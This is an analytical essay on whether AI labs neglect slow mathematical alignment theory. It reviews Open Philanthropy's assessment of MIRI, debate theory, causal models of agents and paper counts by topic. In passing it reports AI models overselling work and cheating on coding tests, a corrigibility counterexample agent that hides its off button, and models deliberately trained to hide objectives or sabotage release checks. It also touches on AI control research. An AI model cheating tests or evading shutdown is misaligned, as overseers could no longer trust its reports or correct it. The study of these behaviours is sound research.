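Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some areas, they check whether a number went up, such as a model's score on an honesty test. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments or formal methods, and he includes mathematics here because checking proofs works so well. In conceptual research, neither is available, so people can only think and argue. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a rather weak record of judging this kind of work.

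He puts formalizing alignment concepts in the conceptual group. One of his examples is a 2016 attempt by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues to formalize reasoning under logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Any competent mathematician can check the proofs in such a paper, but no proof assistant can determine whether the formalization captures good reasoning. Slow mathematical agendas therefore include some of the easiest work to check and some of the hardest.

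In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. They work at UK AISI, which runs the Alignment Project. They count choosing research directions among the important fuzzy tasks that people supervise badly. Training AI agents on human approval makes this worse, because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss.

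They also worry about mistakes that many results share. Ten papers may each suggest that a new model is safe, but if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers. A mathematical theory of agency would be especially vulnerable to this. AI agents could prove a thousand correct theorems from one bad definition in a week, and the theory would look far more solid than it would with the few pages of proofs a human theorist might have written by hand.

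Still, AI systems can produce original definitions as part of a proof. In the Unique Games proof, one of OpenAI's October results, the model invented a new code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards this result for years, called the code "some alien craziness" in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). But the code only had to make the proof work, which Lean could check, whereas a definition of agency has to fit something outside the proof.

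Theorems can also help to choose a definition, as Wentworth and Lorell's did by singling out redundant variables. A theorist could use AI this way by listing the properties a corrigible agent should have and asking a model to prove that a candidate definition implies them or to find a counterexample. The model would probably find the agent that hides the button within minutes. If AI could refute a bad definition in an hour instead of a month, a theorist could test many more definitions. Someone would still have to write the list of properties, and a mistake in it would go unnoticed.

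### AI research on alignment itself

Carlsmith, who has since moved to Anthropic, thinks labs should first automate experimental alignment research, because experiments make the research easier to evaluate. They could then use the automated researchers to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, they might keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and test whether physicists who don't know the subject can use the model to reach the same results. If a method of supervision works there, it might also work on alignment theory that no human can judge directly.

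He is cautiously optimistic that this plan doesn't need major conceptual advances at the start. A lab that agrees has a respectable reason to put off agent foundations, since it expects to have much better theorists later. The plan does require the lab to leave those theorists enough time. A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong argues that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate, because measures such as revenue eventually show whether it worked, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgment. OpenAI seems to share part of this concern. Fortune quotes a post in which the company admits it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement.

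AI may also be weaker at choosing definitions than at proving theorems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that models oversell incomplete work and cheat, and that this seems to get worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Lean would reject a false proof, but it can't check whether a definition is as good as the model claims. On the other hand, a model can quickly find out whether a mathematical step is valid, while experiments can be slow and noisy. Parts of theoretical alignment research might therefore be easier to automate than much of the experimental work that labs prefer.

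So far, the visible attempts to automate alignment research have mostly been experimental. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 work in which AI agents tried to improve a score that people had chosen, called performance gap recovered. The score applies when a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. If the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model could get 80% with perfect supervision but gets 75% with the weak supervisor, the strong model has recovered three quarters of the gap. There has been no comparable public effort to have AI agents work through one of the mathematical agendas, even though labs have used them on hundreds of other mathematical problems.

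Two of the agendas, ARC's and Kosoy's, look ready for AI-written proofs. ARC's central conjecture is precise enough to attack, and researchers can test a proposed estimator by comparing its errors with those of random sampling. AI might also refute the conjecture, which would save ARC years of work. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that many results in complexity theory depended on. Kosoy's problems are well specified, so they would suit a model too. Wentworth's next step and Altair's definitions would benefit less, because nobody has yet written down what a model should prove.

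A lab or a charity could have a model work on Kosoy's problems for very little money relative to its budget. If the model solved most of them, the agenda would no longer be slow enough to make managers reluctant, and people would argue instead about whether its theorems apply to the systems that labs build.

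## The case that the ideas were not good enough

If AI can write the proofs, a mathematical agenda is worth funding only if its theorems are worth proving. Critics say that the results are weak as mathematics, that they don't describe trained neural networks, or that they will arrive too late. One of these criticisms can be true of an agenda when the others aren't, since a deep theorem may have nothing to do with neural networks, and a relevant one may take 30 years. The best evidence comes from people outside the labs, because no lab's rankings or release dates shaped their opinions.

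### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received four papers and one unpublished result. Two of its four technical advisers reviewed each paper, and it commissioned further reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, so the professors' reviews are probably better evidence of how the work looked from outside the labs.

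Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce all five results in about one to three years. This was a harsh verdict on an organization that had spent $1.65 million in 2015. But the sample did not represent MIRI's whole output. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to see what an extra hire might contribute, and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped to write.

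The paper that reviewers liked best, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns software that must check a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel proved that a consistent logical system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the old version cannot simply prove that the new version's reasoning is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program for a proof assistant called HOL that gets around this. If one assumes that n infinite sets of a certain enormous size exist, the old version can check a successor that checks its own successor, and so on for n layers. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project, and pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating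 program.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' paper on "inductive coherence" did less well. It deals with questions such as whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. The answer follows from the definition of π, so standard probability theory gives a 7 a probability of 0 or 1, but anyone who hasn't calculated the digit should say about 1 in 10. The paper defines a property that such estimates should have and gives an algorithm that achieves it. One external reviewer thought the theorems were correct but saw no reason to want that particular property. The reviewer also noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. An algorithm that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, for example, needs 256 steps when n = 3 and more than 10³⁰⁸ when n = 10.

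A third paper, on learning from feedback that may be delayed by any length of time, had gaps in the proof of its main theorem. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and reported that a co-author had published clarifications. He also agreed with another reviewer that the algorithm added little to existing knowledge.

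Soares's best reply was that neither of the last two papers was compelling on its own. One gives a way to respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other gives a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π expects each digit about equally often. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and trying to reconcile them led to logical induction, a more general theory.

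Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A claim priced at $0.30 pays $1 if it is true. The prices count as good if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the market keeps charging $0.30 for claims about the digits of π that are true one time in ten. A trader could keep selling them forever at an average profit of $0.20 each, so good prices must eventually fall towards $0.10. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard, though it is far too slow to use.

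No external reviewer saw the unpublished result in MIRI's submission, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

### One enthusiastic reader

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. After the review it recommended a single grant of $500,000. A year later it changed its mind, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year.

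Open Philanthropy's main reason for making a large grant to MIRI was one very positive review of logical induction. It said the reviewer was a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone like that who was similarly excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. It had become more confident only that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

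Academics accepted some of the other work too. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016), Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers resolved a longstanding open problem in game theory. Players who learn about one another by updating their beliefs must start by giving some probability to the strategies their opponents actually use. This is hard to arrange when those strategies depend on the opponents' beliefs about the players themselves. Leike was an associate of the institute, so the praise is not independent, but a leading peer-reviewed conference accepted the paper. Soares had listed it among MIRI's five best results and thought it the most likely to impress outsiders, but it was not among the five that Open Philanthropy assessed. Vanessa Kosoy's submission, an unfinished draft in 2016, received very mixed reviews. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020)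 reports that the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised version.

The criticism that the mathematics was weak therefore applies more to the typical MIRI paper of 2015 and 2016 than to the best ones. But even the best papers persuaded few people. Dewey wrote in 2017 that the agenda had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising.

### Theories of agents and trained networks

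Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed more firmly about the relevance of agent foundations work than about its technical merit. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable systems are still deep neural networks, so AI development has so far matched the scenario in which the advisers expected the work to help least.

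Dewey gave a fuller version of the argument in 2017. Agent foundations researchers hoped to describe good reasoning completely, from first principles, as AIXI does for an agent with unlimited computing power. Dewey could not find a case where such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought that if such descriptions were going to work for advanced AI, some should already work for current AI. He gave a mature theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, or about 10% after allowing for other research that might make it unnecessary.

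Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, made a similar objection to ARC in 2023. He called its work on heuristic arguments an attempt to solve alignment "via galaxy-brained math proofs". He argued that basically all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often from "dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected progress in alignment to come the same way.

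He is broadly right about the history, and OpenAI's scaling laws and reasoning models both fit it. Alignment is less certain to follow the same course. Engineers who try a hack to make a model more capable can see from its score whether the hack worked. Aschenbrenner argued in the same essay that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably, in which case a failed alignment hack might look like a successful one. He also did not think the labs had a good alternative. He compared their main plan to improvising with crossed fingers, and interpretability to securing a nuclear reactor by doing particle physics. He wanted researchers to use theory to pick methods that might still work on superhuman models, then test those methods on current ones.

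ARC has since moved some way towards that standard. Its algorithm for multilayer perceptrons answers the complaint that the theory has never been applied to a neural network. But the algorithm has succeeded only on networks with random weights, and Aschenbrenner's argument was about trained networks, so three years of work have weakened that argument but not refuted it.

### Neither mathematics nor science

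Altair thinks people misjudge agent foundations because they hold it to the standards of mathematics or science, and it belongs to neither field. Mathematicians can choose any axioms they like, and a theorem can be good without describing anything real. Scientists start from observations and look for a theory that predicts more of them. Altair is using mathematical methods to understand real agents, but does not yet know which mathematical objects represent them. The work therefore has few theorems for mathematicians to assess and no data for scientists.

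Altair believes researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only understanding. Similarly, Altair thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, who knew about calculating machines, could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing anything about transistors.

The anonymous commenter who pointed out that most mathematics never finds a use raised a more damaging objection to comparing agency with computation. Computation may be unusual in having a neat mathematical definition. Many other ideas that seem clear in ordinary thought have never acquired one, and the comparison assumes that agency is among the exceptions. The commenter also noted that we can study two kinds of partial agent, humans and language models. Each behaves like an ideal agent in some ways and not in others. A useful theory should explain which ways, and finding that out requires observing them.

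This is the strongest criticism of Altair's essay because it could hold even if every theorem in the field were correct. It also weakens Altair's worry about the danger of experiments, since nobody needs to build anything dangerous to check a theory against a person or a chatbot.

Another commenter, aysja, replied that relativity, information theory and Turing's account of computation all came largely from thinking, that most experiments are forgotten too, and that the few great conceptual successes account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic answered that such theories lasted because people later checked them against observations. Altair had no theory to check yet, but hoped eventually to produce testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That hope is hard to reconcile with the essay's view that experiments on existing models are useless.

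Cole Wyeth, another theorist, gave an example of a successful prediction. AIXI relies on a "universal distribution", which gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. Wyeth predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from this distribution without any special training, and apparently they are. Wyeth called the evidence very loose, and it is about learning rather than goals. But gathering it took little time and didn't require a dangerous system, so other theorists could try something similar.

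The critic quotes Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, in support. Ngo once argued that intelligence is more like the subject matter of sociology than that of physics. He replied to the comment that he had changed his position dramatically and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

### Running out of time

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy programme, which sought a new way to build AI without the usual training methods, but it continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale. Three years later Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", a judgement that did not cover agent foundations. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. He and his colleagues had lost hope partly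 because they were moving too slowly for the time they thought remained.

MIRI later became pessimistic about the whole field. In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It acknowledged that researchers had not made much progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI", and it put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, and their median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

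MIRI's experience suggests that lab routines are not the whole problem. It had no product to ship and no chief scientist ranking its projects against a language model, and it expected to spend more than $7.4 million in 2020. Its leaders believed in theory more than almost anyone, but they still concluded that it would come too late.

However, a lab cannot use this verdict to defend its own research, because MIRI thought most work elsewhere avoided the core difficulties. Agent foundations was also MIRI's main focus for only about four years, half as long as Shannon spent on his theory of communication. One reader of the 2024 update argued that conceptual work often appears to make no progress until a sudden breakthrough. Physicists, for example, spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein made it unnecessary. The reader also guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original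 approach to alignment. This argument is a fair reason to keep trying, but not to expect a breakthrough within nine years.

David Manheim, who founded ALTER, one of the organisations where Kosoy works, has a better answer to the objection that the theory will come too late. Soon after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, he argued that aligning the first human-level systems is a different task from aligning much more capable ones. Regulation, limited deployment and human oversight might keep the early systems in check for a decade or two, which would give mathematicians that long to produce a theory for the more capable systems.

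Manheim also argued that foundational work can be useful before anyone finishes it, because many experimental safety programmes study problems that theorists identified years earlier. Manheim added that money spent on mathematics takes little away from other safety research, because the field has more funding than it once did and people who are good at this kind of mathematics are not always as good at deep learning.

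His main argument depends on society getting the extra decade, which MIRI doubts. If society does get it, AI systems may do much of the theory, which would make the present work less necessary unless it supplies definitions those systems need.

Even the pessimists' estimates could justify some theory work at a lab. Dewey's 10% and Christiano's similar figure for ARC answer different questions, but both describe work that is unlikely to succeed and would be very valuable if it did, and a few theorists would cost a large lab little. Doubts about the quality of the ideas explain why labs don't make mathematics their main bet, but they explain less well why labs do so little of it.

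### The judges' own filter

Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that it probably would not renew its support two years later without impressive new results or a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the agenda's relevance. It had no models to release and was unusually willing to fund strange research, yet it too asked for work it could judge more easily. Outside reviewers may therefore reject some of the same ideas that lab managers do, and when both reject an idea, they may be making the same mistake.

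MIRI had predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the ideas that eventually proved useful would have "very simple cores", and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think they were obvious. On this view, difficult proofs mostly show that researchers are still confused. This may be true, but it is convenient for MIRI, because it means a bad review is not evidence against its work.

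Soares also gave numerical forecasts before the reviews, which allow a rough check.

| Paper | Soares's forecast for external reviews (bad / so-so / good) | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking software in HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive and exceptionally well written |
| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently correct, but poorly motivated |
| Learning with delayed feedback | 35% / 57% / 8% | Gaps in the main proof, and little that was new |
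| Kosoy's draft | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

The reviewers rated the HOL paper higher than forecast, and Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. The reviewers could recognise good work and find real mistakes, so they were not simply put off by an unfamiliar style. But the paper they praised was also the closest to an established field and came with a working program, so its reception is weaker evidence about how they would treat a good definition that belonged to no field.

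Dewey believed, on the advice of a few philosophers who had studied it closely, that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward. It had few supporters in philosophy, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He mostly rejected the same explanation for agent foundations, partly because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of them. But Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than any other adviser, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Either he understood it better, or people who already find such problems promising are more likely to spend years on them.

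A funder could test these possibilities by paying strong mathematicians with no stake in an agenda to study it for three months. It would choose them at random from a pool so that enthusiasts don't select themselves. Before giving a final judgment, each would have to explain the agenda's reasoning well enough to satisfy the people working on it. If most of them thought better of the agenda at the end than at the beginning, people had probably missed its merits because they were unfamiliar with it. If they understood it and thought worse of it, its defenders could no longer blame the reviewers.

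Agreement between independent definitions would be stronger evidence. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others defined computation in very different ways, then proved that their definitions covered the same functions. This gave mathematicians good reason to think they had found something real before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Agent foundations has no comparable result so far. If researchers who began with Kosoy's learning theory and researchers who began with Wentworth's abstractions arrived at equivalent definitions of an agent, the critic who suspects that agency has no neat definition would have a much weaker case.

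A reader can examine how a research programme fails. Stuart Armstrong once proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone switches it off, and MIRI's researchers found that it didn't work. Yudkowsky counted this as progress because it turned a vague worry about off switches into a precise open problem. A theorist with no theorem after three years could publish each abandoned definition with its counterexample. If each counterexample rules out a whole family of definitions, the theorist is probably learning something. But if the same difficulty keeps returning under new names, a funder has good reason to stop funding the work.

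## Testing the two explanations against cases

The workflow and quality explanations are both consistent with the shortage of slow mathematics at labs, so the useful cases for choosing between them are those where their predictions differ. The table uses the moderate version of the workflow claim, that labs can support slow theory but do so less often than it deserves.

| What to look at | Workflow explanation predicts | Quality explanation predicts |
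|---|---|---|
| Theory inside labs | It lasts if it brings early results or helps a product | It lasts if the theorems are good and bear on real systems |
| Why theory projects stop | Time or support runs out before anyone finds a flaw | Researchers find a flaw or a problem they can't solve |
| Theorists who leave a lab | They make better progress elsewhere | They meet the same obstacles elsewhere |
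| Slow work that isn't mathematical | Labs drop it unless it shows steady results | Labs keep it while it looks promising |
| Quick results with little commercial value | This research grows | It grows only if researchers learn from it |

Some cases will fit either explanation. OpenAI's reasoning programme could show regular scores and was also a very good idea, so its survival is unsurprising under both. A case favours one explanation only if it would be clearly more surprising under the other.

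### What the paper counts can show

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers looked through the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three. They put each paper in the category that fitted best, usually after reading only the title and abstract. Human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, for 24%. Safety by design, which in their scheme includes agent foundations, had two papers.

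A few classification decisions matter a lot here because the count is only two papers, and two more would have doubled it. Delaney and colleagues treat debate as a form of human feedback, so their largest category may include some theory. A search for safety terms could also miss a mathematical paper whose title contains none of them, unless the company's website listed it. The count excludes work the labs kept private or published only as blog posts.

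*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Five companies contributed to 383 of them and six American universities to 795. A language model sorted the papers into eight categories, none of them for theory. Apart from material taken from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, the search included only papers that mentioned terms such as "language model" or "transformer". It would have missed most theorems about idealized agents, so the study can't be used to estimate how much mathematics labs do.

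Strauss and colleagues found that papers on high-risk uses and harms after release, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical applications, made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The universities had 53 papers on misinformation and the companies had 8. Such research can produce measurements within months, and the companies have the best data for it, so a preference for visible results can't explain why they publish so little of it. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They think lab research is too theoretical, which is nearly the reverse of Wentworth's complaint.

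A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers every paper accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 until this summer. A language model read 55,794 titles and abstracts, identified 2,328 safety papers and assigned each to one of 17 topics. The categories in the two counts don't match exactly, but the proportions are similar.

| Topic | Lab papers, 2022 to mid-2024 (Delaney and colleagues) | Conference safety papers, 2019 to mid-2026 |
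|---|---|---|
| Human feedback or alignment training | 31 (39%) | 457 (20%) |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Safety by design or agent foundations | 2 (3%) | 27 (1%) |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |

The conferences accepted more than five times as many papers on agent foundations as on model organisms. This is evidence against the view that conference reviewers keep out theory in favour of demonstrations. But some papers that use model organisms may be categorised under deception or interpretability, and labs publish much of their work on model organisms on their blogs.

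People who count papers have missed work published on blogs before. In *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke classified 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and found that safety made up a falling share of Anthropic's output. A reader pointed out that the count had missed the posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that labs rarely publish their work on making frontier models more capable, so safety's share of published research is a poor guide to its share of all research.

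The counts fit either explanation. A theorem that a manager discouraged and a theorem that nobody thought worth proving are equally absent from them.

### What happened to a forecast from 2024

Delaney and colleagues also predicted which topics labs would neglect in the next few years. They asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful. Model organisms did badly on all three. News that a company had trained a deceptive model might alarm people, and the results could encourage regulation or expose the company to lawsuits. A small, deliberately flawed model would also teach engineers little about improving products. Safety by design did badly too because it was speculative, hard to require by law and unlikely to improve current models.

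They expected the incentives to stay weak for both, though they noted that Anthropic had pioneered model organisms and might continue anyway, which it did. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has 49 entries from March 2025 to July 2026, and the summaries of at least seven describe work on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. In one project, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and used it to study ways of finding such objectives. In another, they tested whether Anthropic's pre-release checks would catch a model trained to sabotage the company. In a third, they released 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours so that others could compare auditing methods.

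None of the 49 summaries describes a theorem. The closest to safety by design is a training method that keeps dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which developers can switch off. It builds a safeguard into the model but doesn't prove that the safeguard works. In February 2025 the blog described a method for forecasting rare behaviours from limited tests, which addresses a danger that ARC hopes to detect from a network's weights. Anthropic's researchers evidently see this danger and have chosen to address it by testing.

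Delaney and colleagues thought both topics were commercially unattractive, yet only one grew. An obvious difference is that its results are easier to demonstrate. A researcher can train a flawed model, try to detect the flaw and report a success rate within weeks, but can't do that with an unfinished definition of agency. Growth in the more easily demonstrated topic is what the workflow explanation predicts, and it suggests that labs' preference for visible results is at least partly separate from their commercial interests.

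But model organisms also let researchers check something they couldn't easily check otherwise. When trainers choose a model's hidden goal, they can tell whether an auditor has found the right one. A lab that cared only about research quality might therefore also choose to work on model organisms. They also became more useful to the business than the forecast assumed, because a company can use them to test its release checks. The growth is well documented only at Anthropic, whose researchers had started the work and presumably wanted to continue. Delaney and colleagues had deliberately left companies' values out of their analysis.

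IAPS's forecast for control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, was more accurate. The think tank found no lab papers on the topic but expected labs to take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. A reader of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, its post about the report, asked why IAPS was more hopeful about control when companies seemed to have equally little incentive to study it. Anthropic has since published several posts on control, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists it among the subjects of a Google DeepMind team. Like model organisms, control lets researchers measure success on current models. Ease of demonstration predicted the growth of both topics better than commercial incentives did.

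### Debate theory

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both paid for theory about debate between AIs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in 2018. They compared it to a game too complicated for the human judge to analyse. If a game lasts 20 moves and offers 30 choices at each, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to play it. A judge can't examine them all, but if two perfect players each choose their strongest replies, the judge only needs to check the one game they play.

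In complexity-theory terms, a judge with a reasonable amount of time can use perfect debaters to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The same paper included an experiment in which two programs argued about a handwritten digit in front of a judge that saw only six of its pixels. Their arguments raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. A manager who didn't follow the theorem could still understand that result.

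Perfect debaters don't exist, and an honest debater might need more computing power than is possible to defend the truth. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found a related problem in debates between people. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge can check only one, an honest debater who has to guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the mistake.

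In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras at Google DeepMind proved that, for suitable problems, the honest side of a debate can win with a reasonable amount of computing even if the dishonest side has vastly more. Two years later, they published a way to handle some of the long, misleading arguments, under further assumptions. Irving had moved to UK AISI by then. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Google DeepMind still had a team for amplified oversight, which includes debate.

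Theorists at labs have therefore worked on debate, on and off, for at least seven years. Debate had advantages that agent foundations lacks. It concerned a method for training and supervising models that labs already wanted to improve, complexity theory supplied the definitions, and researchers could divide the work into theorems that took a year or two each. The case fits either explanation. The main obstacles were scientific, as the quality explanation predicts, but the early experiment and regular papers would also have helped the work pass a legibility filter.

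### Causal models of agents

Google DeepMind has also supported work much closer to agent foundations. Its researchers draw diagrams of what causes what in an agent's surroundings, then use them to work out what the agent has an incentive to influence. They published early work on these diagrams in 2019, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* still lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among the lab's safety teams.

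Delaney and colleagues cite two of its papers from 2022 under safety by design. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. An ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. A person who wanted to be warm would soon stop using the heater. Researchers can in principle test a real system against this definition by changing the effects of its actions and seeing whether it adapts.

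The other paper, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, is about goals that an agent might achieve in a harmful way. Suppose a recommendation system gains ten clicks, six because it finds articles that people already want and four because it changes their opinions. Ordinary training rewards it for all ten. The paper describes how to reward it for only the first six, by subtracting the effect that passes through people's opinions. The designer needs a causal model that separates the two effects.

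In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a more general result. Any agent that keeps its regret low across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. People in agent foundations hope for results like this, which hold whatever the agent's design.

This case refutes the strongest workflow claim, that labs can't do such work at all. It is also somewhat surprising under the moderate claim, because the work had no obvious product and didn't improve a current language model's score. The quality explanation fits better, because the group's definitions were clear enough to test, its theorems applied to learning systems, and the lab kept supporting it.

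However, the group could publish every year or so, which Altair could not do, and it belonged to a lab with an unusually academic culture. The diagrams will also be much harder to apply to a large language model, since nobody can yet say which variables belong in them. The programme shows that Google DeepMind will support mathematics about agents when it can be published in fairly small pieces, but not how the lab would treat a theorist who had published nothing for three years.

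### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years on leave at OpenAI from 2022. He was a visiting scientist working on the theoretical foundations of AI safety (interview with Filan, 2023). When he joined, he said he was following his former student Christiano, who had helped start the company's safety group. So OpenAI recruited a theorist deliberately, when it employed people who understood why one might be useful.

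His best-known result there was a watermark for text, which he worked out soon after he arrived. A language model normally gives each possible next word a probability and picks one at random. In Aaronson's method, a secret key assigns each word a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. If the word's probability is pᵢ, the model picks the word with the largest value of

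rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

A short calculation shows that each word is still chosen with probability exactly pᵢ, so the text is no worse. But someone with the key can recalculate the numbers and see that they are suspiciously high for the chosen words. When two words are equally likely, the chosen word's number averages 2/3, while in text written without the key it averages 1/2. After 200 such choices, the difference is about eight standard deviations, which is far too large to be luck. If only one word makes sense, the method leaves no trace because the model has no choice to make.

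OpenAI never used the watermark. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson explains that the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind has put a very similar watermark into Gemini as part of SynthID, but people must apply to use the detector, and Aaronson says the company has been stingy with access.

The mathematics was sound, quick and easy to demonstrate, so neither a legibility filter nor doubts about its quality explain why OpenAI left it unused. A student can evade the method by asking for an essay in French and having another program translate it, but Google's decision suggests that this weakness wasn't decisive. The case fits the part of the workflow explanation about companies' rewards. It also resembles Wentworth's story of the chief executive who prefers ideas that don't interfere with his plans. Because this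 theory wasn't slow, the case provides little evidence about whether labs are patient with slow theory.

OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about debate, and wanted Aaronson more for that than for the watermark. The team hoped that famous theorems would show how a weak but honest checker could force a powerful AI to tell the truth. Those theorems assume that someone has already written the claim in mathematical form. Nobody knows how to do that for a claim such as "this AI will be nice", and Aaronson wonders whether doing so is "like, 90% of the problem". He still hopes something will come of the idea.

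OpenAI had wanted this theory and had hired someone well qualified to develop it. Aaronson attributes the lack of a breakthrough to the difficulty of the problem, and he doesn't mention reviews or launches getting in the way. His later experience also supports the quality explanation. He now has a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to build a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment. After a few years on the subject, he says he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do, only a collection of problems where theory has helped or might help.

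One of those problems came from Christiano. Consider a neural network that outputs several numbers. Someone with its weights wants to know whether, for every possible input, at least one of them is positive. A random network would almost certainly fail for some input. Christiano conjectures that if a particular network never fails, there should be a short piece of evidence that lets a checker tell it from a random one with high confidence. On this view, such an unlikely property shouldn't be a coincidence. Aaronson doubts this and suspects that some networks may have the property for no reason anyone can find.

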